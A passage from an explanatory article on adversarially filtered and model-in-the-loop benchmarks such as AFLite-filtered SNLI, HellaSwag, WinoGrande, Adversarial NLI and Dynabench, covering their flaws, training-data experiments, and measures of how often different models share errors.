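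Results for images were weaker. A model trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept got 10.4% of a set of unusual photographs right, compared with 8.5% for a random 40%. The same model trained on all of ImageNet got 20.6%. The 1.9-point gain from filtering made up for only a small part of the accuracy lost by discarding most of the images.

AFLite therefore removes real surface cues, and training without them helps most on tests designed so that models relying on those cues answer incorrectly. Such training improves general performance much less reliably.

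The filtered SNLI was also harder for people. Their accuracy, which Le Bras and colleagues calculated from five people's labels for each pair, fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Human answers therefore disagreed with the key nearly twice as often, as one would expect if flawed pairs survive this filter too. In one surviving pair, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the second is "A man giving a speech". According to the key, the second does not follow from the first, but plenty of readers would disagree.

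### BERT, SWAG and HellaSwag

SWAG stayed difficult for only a few months. Google's language model BERT appeared later in 2018 and scored over 86%, close to the human 88%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the caption that came before, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model at SWAG's release had scored with the captions and word order intact.

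The problem came partly from the shallow filter and partly from the language model that wrote SWAG's endings. When the team repeated adversarial filtering with BERT as the classifier but still used endings from that language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The endings were so distinctive that the algorithm could not find enough that BERT would misclassify. With endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%.

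HellaSwag, the rebuilt test, used GPT to write endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. It used video captions again and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Before people checked the video questions, BERT got 25.5% of them right, which is about chance, but people got only 60%. Many of the machine-written endings that fooled BERT were reasonable, so much of the initial difficulty came from questions with more than one good answer. Workers flagged these endings and the team replaced them, until people got 94% of the video questions right and BERT about 52%.

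People scored 95.6% on the finished set of 70,000 questions, and BERT scored 47.3%. Every other model the team tried did worse than BERT, even though BERT was the model used to filter the questions. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that reaching human level would take a billion hours on a single graphics chip, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

Models improved on several filtered benchmarks within a year or two of their release. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best score rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

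A low score at release is thus good evidence about the filter model and its contemporaries, but weak evidence about how long the test will last. Some of the difficulty depends on which model did the filtering. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the version of SNLI filtered with its own embeddings, 71.4% on a version filtered with BERT, and 78.9% on one filtered with an older, weaker system. Their differences in size explain little of the gap, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset as small as the smallest version. But even the weaker filters left a test that was harder for RoBERTa than the original, so the questions they removed were not easy only for the models that did the filtering.

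Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually and proposed rebuilding such tests with each new generation of models. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that this can go on forever. For example, a dataset might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. No single word predicts the label, so a filter that checks only single words would remove nothing. A stronger filter would treat pairs of words as cues too, because they predict the label perfectly. But those pairs also carry the meaning of the phrases, and without them a model would have nothing to learn.

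### HellaSwag re-examined in 2025

HellaSwag remained in wide use long after models had passed 90%. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in its validation set, the part that researchers normally use for testing. It flagged these problems:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
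| The question has grammatical errors | 39.7% |
| More than one ending is equally good | 21.1% |
| Every ending is implausible | 4.1% |
| The key marks the wrong ending | 3.7% |

Some of these counts are less reliable than they look. For a revised version of the paper, which used a different model for the checking, two people labelled 100 questions by hand. They almost never agreed on which endings were equally good, and the team dropped that category from its later analysis as too subjective. The 21.1% therefore suggests that such questions exist, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many there are.

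Wrong answer keys are rarer than in Humanity's Last Exam, presumably because the right ending came from a real text and people had checked it. The faults are mostly in the machine-written endings, and they make a question easier because a model can rule out an ending that makes no sense in any context. But models did worse on ungrammatical questions.

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the question and showed ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, partly because the models were good at choosing the right ending. Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 92% right with the question and 70% without it, so at least 62% of its answers had to be the same and correct. Its 70% score without the question is more informative than the share of unchanged answers, since guessing would give 25%. Some of that score could come from having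 seen the questions in training, though the smaller models also repeated many of their wrong answers, which remembering the correct answers would not explain.

BERT had scored 74.8% on SWAG without the captions, and HellaSwag was meant to prevent this. It worked for BERT, but the endings still contained cues that models six years later could use.

To fix this, the team made GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 questions. They removed faulty questions and any that at least seven of the ten models could answer from the endings alone. The smaller models then scored below chance when shown only the endings. That result is expected when the same models are used to filter the questions and to test the filtered set, so it cannot show that the next generation of models will find no cues in the endings.

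### Skills that disappear from the test

The filter model may get a question right because of a cue or because it has the skill the question is meant to test. Filtering removes the question in either case. Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial filtering can therefore remove whole skills from a benchmark because the filter model already has them. A new model that lacks one of those skills will not lose points for it.

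Suppose a task needs two skills, handling negation and counting, and a pool has 500 questions on each. The filter model solves 95% of the negation questions and 40% of the counting questions. Removing what it solves leaves 25 questions on negation and 300 on counting. Now compare two new models, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the filter model's:

| | Negation | Counting | Full pool | Filtered set |
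|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Model Y | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 72% |

Model Y is better at the task as a whole, but Model X scores much higher on the filtered set, because filtering has cut negation from half of the test to 8%. Phang and colleagues have tested whether filtering shifts the rankings of real models like this. Bowman and Dahl add that filtering gives researchers a reason to build models that are merely different from the filter model. For instance, someone could train a new model only on text the filter model had never seen, so that the two would make different mistakes.

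The deleted questions suggest this is a real risk. AFLite removed a pair from SNLI in which the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the second is "A man smiles". Recognising that the second sentence follows from the first is a basic part of the task. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove questions that are genuinely easy.

AFLite removed a WinoGrande question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found one of them exciting, where the task is to say which. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a cue, because a model can match two positive words, "loved" and "exciting". But people enjoy what they find exciting, and a person would probably use that fact to answer the question. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that much of common sense consists of associations that usually hold,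 and that a model ought to know them.

AFLite also damaged a safeguard that WinoGrande's writers built in. Twins protect against word associations, since a model that always prefers the same name will get one twin right and the other wrong. AFLite scores each sentence separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the final questions had lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half.

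Defenders of filtering can reply that one test doesn't have to measure everything. If the filter removes easy negation questions, a separate test can cover negation. Bowman and Dahl suggest something close to this, with frequent testing on ordinary benchmarks and occasional adversarial rounds. In the example above, Model X gets 69% of the 675 deleted questions right and Model Y gets 88%, so reporting that score next to the filtered one would show Model X's weakness. A random sample of a few hundred deleted questions would be enough.

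The reply works only if somebody keeps the deleted questions and tests models on them. A separate test written from scratch is a poorer substitute, because an automatic filter doesn't label what it removes, so the builder may not know which skills are missing. High scores on the deleted questions also need some caution, since those questions contain the surface cues.

The WinoGrande team released about 31,000 of the deleted questions, but as extra training data. The test questions all came from the filtered set. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores that developers later reported on the benchmark, including 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. None of them comes with a separate score for the questions that AFLite removed.

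## Asking people to write questions that a model gets wrong

AFLite and similar filters can only choose among existing questions. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, people write new questions and a model answers each one immediately, so they can see its mistakes and target its weaknesses. Other people then confirm that the model's answer was wrong. In the full version, researchers retrain the model on the new questions and begin another round against the improved model. The submission test for Humanity's Last Exam was like a single round without the retraining.

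Researchers hoped that questions written to make a model fail would provide tests that stay hard as models improve, and training data that teaches models what they lack. Two careful experiments on this training data conflict less than their seemingly opposite results suggest.

### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected sentences in three rounds, using the same task as SNLI. A crowd worker received a short passage and one of three labels (follows, contradicts or neither), and wrote a sentence to fit that label. The model answered immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, two other people judged the sentence, and a third broke ties.

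The first filter model was BERT, trained on SNLI and the similar but more varied MultiNLI. For the second round, the team switched to RoBERTa and added fact-checking data and the first round's items to the training data. For the third, they added the second round's items. In both later rounds, each attempt went to one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random, so that workers could not rely on one model's quirks.

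| Round | Filter model | Items collected | Model disagreed with the writer | Failures confirmed by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 19,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 103,000 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The training sets include sentences that the model got right, but the test sets contain only confirmed failures. There are 1,000 of these from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third.

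The last two columns fit the arithmetic for flawed items. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in the first round but only about 49% in the second and third, when the filter model was stronger. Some of the unconfirmed items were probably reasonable sentences that people read differently. Even so, without the check, about half of the test items from the later rounds would have had a doubtful answer key.

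The check seems to have worked well. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist went through all 3,200 items in the development sets, which the team had built in the same way as the test sets, and disagreed with the answer key on only 2% to 3% of them. Humanity's Last Exam had a disagreement rate of 15.4%, by its organisers' own count. A stranger can check a sentence about a short passage in a minute, but can rarely check a research-level chemistry question that quickly.

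### What the writers learned to exploit

The same linguist labelled each item with the kinds of inference it required. An item could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, comparison, cause and effect) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Outside knowledge or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
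| Tricky (wordplay, reordered syntax, hints) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |

One passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The writer claimed that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. That was true of the two films in 2019, but the model called it a contradiction. The item is clever, but its answer key was correct for only a year.

Williams and colleagues suggest that workers found BERT weak on numbers and wrote many sentences involving them, and that retraining then fixed the weakness, so later models got fewer of these sentences wrong. The timing only partly fits this explanation. The second round's models had already trained on the first round's items, yet the share of numerical items barely fell. The big drop came in the third round, when five out of six development items used news, fiction, speeches and other sources instead of Wikipedia. Those passages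 probably contain fewer birth dates and release years, so the change of source may explain much of the drop.

### "Beat the AI" and Dynabench

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reading comprehension, producing a dataset also known as AdversarialQA. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model's answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with theirs, and workers kept trying until the model got a question wrong. The team collected three separate sets of 12,000 questions, each against a different model, instead of retraining one model over several rounds. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older and weaker system. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions in the same format.

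Workers wrote a question that the model got wrong on 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. The questions that stronger models got wrong were also harder for people. At least one of three other workers could answer 88% of the questions in the BiDAF set, compared with 83% in the RoBERTa set. The team dropped the questions that none of the three could answer from the test sets, though it acknowledged that some of them were probably valid.

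Chance played a part here too, although these models always give the same answer to the same question. The BERT model that the writers faced got none of the questions in its test set exactly right, because the set included only questions it had failed. When the team retrained BERT on the same data from a different random starting point, it got 19% of them exactly right. Nearly a fifth of the questions had therefore fooled the original model only because of chance in its training.

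A group led by Facebook's AI researchers turned the method into a public platform, which Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe. It opened with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 36,406 |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 |

The first two tasks started from Adversarial NLI and "Beat the AI". For the hate speech task, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, and started with a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. For about half of the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also wrote a second version, changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label. For the sentiment task, workers produced more varied sentences when they edited a line from a real review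 than when they wrote from scratch.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that writers may produce unnatural text, or concentrate so much on the latest model's weaknesses that the next model loses skills the earlier rounds had tested. They recommend testing on all rounds, and on good ordinary test sets as well. The method is also expensive. An item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI.

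### A randomised comparison

To find out whether questions written this way make better training data, researchers need a comparison group that differs only in whether a model was present. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA (a similar language model), or to write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each and got the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. The study involved 984 workers, including those who checked questions, and cost about $50,000.

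The team then built three training sets of the same size, about 11,300 questions each for the BERT comparison. The first contained only questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those BERT had answered correctly. The third came from the group that worked without a model. The team balanced the sets by passage and trained three models on each.

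These are some of the results for RoBERTa, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key:

| Test set | No model present | Tried to fool BERT (random choice) | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beat the AI", RoBERTa set | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| "Beat the AI", BERT set | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP (mostly reasoning with numbers) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
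| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests, including DROP, whose writers also had to write questions that a model got wrong, but it hurt results on most ordinary tests. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on questions written without a model, by more than ten points on six of them.

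Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Both sets of questions came from the same workers and the same passages. All three models did better on all 12 outside datasets when trained on the random choice of questions than when trained on only those that had fooled BERT.

Kaushik and colleagues found some evidence of the cause. Of the 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the group written without a model. Workers apparently noticed that BERT was good at finding dates and asked for them less often, much as automatic filtering can remove a whole skill from a benchmark. Errors in the questions may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of them and flawed questions would have been more common among BERT's apparent failures.

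### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They could not afford many rounds on a broad task, so they reduced the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not. The team ran 20 rounds, each taking about a day, with three separate groups of more than 100 workers:

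- one group wrote with no model present;
- one faced the same RoBERTa model in every round;
- one faced a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after each round on everything the group had written.

Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 in total. About 7,000 of these passed a check by at least three other people. The team tested the resulting models on nearly 1,000 new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. Researchers had written these sentences without a model, and ordinary people got 93.2% of them right.

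After four rounds, the data written without a model gave the best results, but by round 20 the data written against a retrained model was ahead. It gave 84.4% correct and 26% fewer errors than the data written without a model, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. The data written against an unchanging model finished in between. The sentences written against the retrained model were longer and more varied, and their syntax grew more complex from round to round.

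The team also trained ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the writing. It scored 85.8% with the data from the retrained-model group and 83.1% with the ordinary data, so some of the benefit carried over, but the gain was only about half as many points as for the model used in the writing. Each adversarial sentence cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but may still have been good value, since adding more ordinary sentences was by then helping little.

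The advantage disappeared on texts other than the ten paragraphs. On HANS and part of MultiNLI, all three final models did about as well as each other and the model the team had started with.

### Why the two experiments differ

The two teams' results seem to conflict mostly because they were measured on different data. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new questions about the paragraphs used in training. Kaushik and colleagues found their losses on other datasets, where Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round experiment showed no gain either. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that adversarial data improves a model's general ability.

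The amount of data per passage may partly explain the remaining difference between no gain and a loss. By round 20, Wallace and colleagues had about 700 checked sentences for each paragraph, enough to cover many of the ways a sentence can relate to the paragraph. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage in the BERT comparison. If writers concentrate on a few weaknesses at first and move on only when the model has learned them, a single round will give a lopsided sample. The early lead of ordinary data in the twenty-round experiment is consistent with this.

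The mixture of data probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues started with a model already trained on several large ordinary datasets, and they kept every sentence that passed the check, including those the model got right. Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results when they trained only on questions that had fooled a model. When they added 23,100 ordinary questions, much of the loss disappeared. RoBERTa's deficit on TriviaQA shrank only from 10.0 points to 9.2 with the questions that had fooled BERT, but from 3.7 to 1.3 with the randomly chosen questions.

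"Beat the AI" reports a similar result. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD (by a measure that gives partial credit) after training on 10,000 ordinary questions. The score fell to 80.0 when it trained instead on questions that beat BiDAF, 75.1 with those that beat BERT and 72.1 with those that beat RoBERTa itself. But when Bartolo and colleagues added any of these three sets to the whole of SQuAD, the score was about 86.5, at least as high as with SQuAD alone. Adding the third set also raised the score on questions that had beaten RoBERTa from 26.7 to 45.9.

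An experiment running many rounds over thousands of passages, with tests on outside datasets, would settle how much the number of rounds matters. An experiment of that size was impractical, so Wallace and colleagues chose ten paragraphs.

### When more rounds stop helping

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes repeated rounds of question-writing and retraining mathematically, under generous assumptions. It assumes that every case has a right answer and that the type of model used could in principle learn them all. In each round, writers find all the cases that the current model gets wrong and label them correctly. The next model trains on the original data and all the failures found so far, in equal parts, and gets at most a share ε of that mixture wrong. After the last round, a vote among all the models decides the answer to each case.

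Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represents the real task well. The first model is wrong on up to 1% of cases. Those failures make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% limit. The first two models are wrong together on at most 0.02% of all cases. The second model may be wrong on up to 2% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third model is wrong together with the first on at most 0.03% of all cases, and with the second on at most 0.06%. The vote fails only when at least two of the three models are wrong, so it fails on at most 0.11% of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

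More rounds may not help, because Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote can still be wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases however many rounds there are. With equal mixing, each old set of failures also becomes a smaller part of the training data as new ones arrive. Once there are 100 equal parts, a model could lose what was learned in an earlier round, getting that part completely wrong, and still stay within its 1% error limit.

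This is a worst case, and real models might avoid it. To see how often they do, the team simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. They used only examples that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the average error levelled off above zero however long the process ran.

The stall after three rounds may be consistent with the steady gains over 20 rounds in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, because the theory's rounds are much larger. In the theory, the writers find *every* failure before retraining begins. Real writers with 550 attempts find only a small sample, so 20 real rounds may amount to fewer than three theoretical ones.

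The theory's result on bad labels probably matters more in practice. Suppose 5% of items in a yes-or-no task have random labels. Any model will get about half of those wrong, which is 2.5% of all items. If ε is 1%, the model makes mistakes on at most another 1%, so at least 71% of its failures will have random labels. If the next round's data is half original items and half failures, more than a third of it will have random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that such items come to make up a substantial part of the training data whenever their share of the pool is larger than ε. Better models have a smaller ε, so they need cleaner labels for this process to work.

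### Checking that people still do better

Questions that once fooled a model are useful as an adversarial test only while people can still answer them better than models can. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of this called AdvScore. They used 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models to fit a version of item response theory with one more parameter than the Rasch model:

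P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (ability − difficulty)))

The extra parameter, γ, describes how strongly success on a question depends on a solver's ability. If a question is ambiguous, able solvers do little better than weak ones, so γ is close to zero.

AdvScore starts with the predicted chance that a skilled person answers a question correctly and subtracts the predicted chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average for their own group. The score is lower if the predictions for expert humans vary widely, which may mean the question is badly posed, and higher if the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

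| Dataset | Human lead over models | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

AdvQA is the team's own set of 182 questions. Trivia experts wrote them while seeing several older models' answers, and the team removed questions that editors or players found unclear. TrickMe contains trivia questions from an earlier project of the same kind. FM2 consists of claims to fact-check, and Bamboogle consists of general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they no longer work as adversarial tests. TrickMe's score was the highest in 2020 but then fell sharply.

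The starting point of that decline is uncertain because the 2020 scores compare people with only one system. AdvQA's lead may partly reflect stronger human players, since teams of trivia experts answered its questions alongside crowd workers, while only crowd workers answered Bamboogle's. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so a positive score doesn't mean people would still beat the models of 2026.

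## Whether one model's failures are shared by others

AdvScore compares models with people. A benchmark builder also needs to know how models compare with one another, because the filter model is rarely the one anyone wants to test. If other models of similar ability fail the same items, those items are hard for models in general. If they don't, the items mostly reflect the filter model's quirks.

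### Giving the failed items to a second model

We can extend the earlier retest example to measure this. In that example, model A had a 90% chance of solving each of 500 items and a 10% chance of solving each of another 500. It scored 18% when rerun on the items it had failed.

Now give A's failures to model B, which also solves half of the full pool. If B finds the same items hard, it will do as well as A did on the rerun, 18%. If B has its own hard items, unrelated to A's, then A's failures are just an ordinary sample of the pool for B, which will score 50%. A real model will probably land somewhere in between, and its position shows how far the failures are A's own:

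(B's score on A's failures − A's rerun score) / (B's score on the full pool − A's rerun score)

If B scores 34%, the result is (34 − 18) / (50 − 18), or one half. B would get this score if it shared A's difficulties on half of the pool and had unrelated ones on the other half.

The comparison only works if models A and B are about equally able. A much stronger B would score well on A's failures even if the same items were hardest for both.

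### Correcting agreement for chance

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of items even if their mistakes are unrelated. Raw agreement therefore mostly reflects accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a measure called *error consistency* that removes this part:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

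Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies, and observed agreement is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Unrelated mistakes would give a value of 0, and a value of 1 means the models fail exactly the same items.

Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each:

| Question | Key | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (varies) | right | right | both right |
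| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | only A right |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | only B right |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | both wrong, same answer |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | both wrong, same answer |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 | both wrong, different answers |

Each model gets six of the ten questions right. They are both right or both wrong on eight questions, compared with 5.2 expected by chance, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

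When two models are equally accurate, error consistency also equals 1 minus the ratio of B's score on the items A fails to B's overall score. In the table, B gets 25% of A's failures right (one of four) and 60% of all items, and 1 − 25/60 is again 0.58. In the example with 1,000 items, a B with exactly the same difficulties as A would reach only 1 − 18/50, or 0.64, because luck decides many of the individual answers. Two models can therefore have a middling error consistency even when their difficulties are nearly identical.

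Error consistency counts question 10 as agreement, although the models gave different answers. CAPA, the measure introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), counts it as disagreement. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Its expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the models in the table put all their probability on the answers they gave, observed agreement is 0.70, expected agreement is 0.41 (0.36 + 0.16/3), and CAPA is 0.49.

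### Photographs that a ResNet-50 failed

ImageNet-A is a good test of whether failures carry over to other models. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of animals and objects from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran the photographs through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and removed any that either version got right in any of ten crops or whose correct label either version gave more than 15% confidence. From the rest, they hand-picked clear photographs of a single subject. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 made the final set. The whole set has 7,500 photographs, and the team estimated that its own graduate students could label about 90% correctly.

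| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, with ten times more training images | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs of these 200 classes right. DenseNet-121 was not used to filter the photographs, yet it did no better on the filtered set than a new ResNet-50, so hardly any of the difficulty was specific to ResNet-50. Later designs did better, but even the best misclassified more than 70% of the filtered photographs.

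Wrong labels explain little of this. In a blind check for *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one person found that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, roughly the same share as in ordinary ImageNet. Choosing the photographs by hand probably kept the share down.

Filters for text have been less consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a language benchmark where BERT's errors did not reliably carry over to the weaker GPT, although on HellaSwag every other model did worse than BERT.

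### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. These were Helm, with 71 models, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

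Agreement on wrong answers is measured only on questions that both models failed, so it doesn't show how often models fail the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. A filter requiring all 15 to fail would therefore keep less than 2% of the questions, while a filter using only the best model would keep almost 10%.

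The overlap was greater in *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven systems on 32 difficult medical cases. All seven failed 11 of them. Pairs of systems had the same result, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated. This gives an error consistency of roughly 0.23, which means the systems shared some failures, but each also had many that the others did not all share.

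### More capable models and more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which corrects for chance agreement, rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend.

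Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong answer more often, by about 5 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points on Helm. Both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

Newer models fit the trend in at least one setting. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and the correlation for them was 0.20. (For equally accurate models, this correlation is the same as error consistency.) Using judges from different companies hardly helped.

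*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) is a counterexample to this trend. It tested 12 models on everyday questions with a misleading detail. The weaker open-weight models had the most similar failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual ones. The trend may depend on the kind of question.

### Hard for models or hard for everyone

Error consistency assumes that an unrelated model would be as likely to fail one item as any other. But some items are harder than others, and models could fail the same ones for that reason alone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data using item response theory, which gives each item its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

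This result doesn't count against failure selection, which is supposed to find items that models fail because the items are hard. But a second experiment makes it less reassuring. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, and it grew as they added models from other companies. With only similar models in the data, the method had treated their shared weaknesses as difficulty, because it can't distinguish a hard item from one that exposes a weakness shared by every model in the data.

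Human answers provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 MultiNLI items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the models was right 72% of the time, while independent judges were predicted to reach 94%. Differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only 7% to 14% of that gap. The models also shared a tendency to claim contradictions falsely, which accounted for about half of the errors when all nine were wrong.

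Two other studies also found that models resemble each other more than they resemble people in what they find difficult or get wrong. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese exams by difficulty. The rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.86, but Qwen's correlated at only 0.04 with the ranking for human candidates. The sample was small, and the rankings were of whole exams rather than single questions. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50. It was as high as 0.71 for some pairs of image networks.

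When different models fail on the same item, that is good evidence that the item is hard for models, but much weaker evidence of whether people would find it hard.

### Agreement that comes from flawed items

A wrong answer key can make models appear to share mistakes. If two capable models both give the correct answer to a question whose key is wrong, both are marked wrong, and all the measures above count this as agreement on an error.

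The effect is larger for better models. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and both models always give the true answer to those. On the other 95%, their mistakes are completely unrelated:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Same "wrong" answer when both fail | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.32 |

The better pair of models seems to make much more similar mistakes, although its real mistakes are as unrelated as the weaker pair's. Flawed questions could therefore explain part of why mistakes look more similar as models become more capable.

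Image classifiers clearly share failures. Of the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers failed on, 61% had a wrong label, as described earlier. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. The classifiers gave the recorded label just 0.7% of the time when run again on eight new crops of each photograph.

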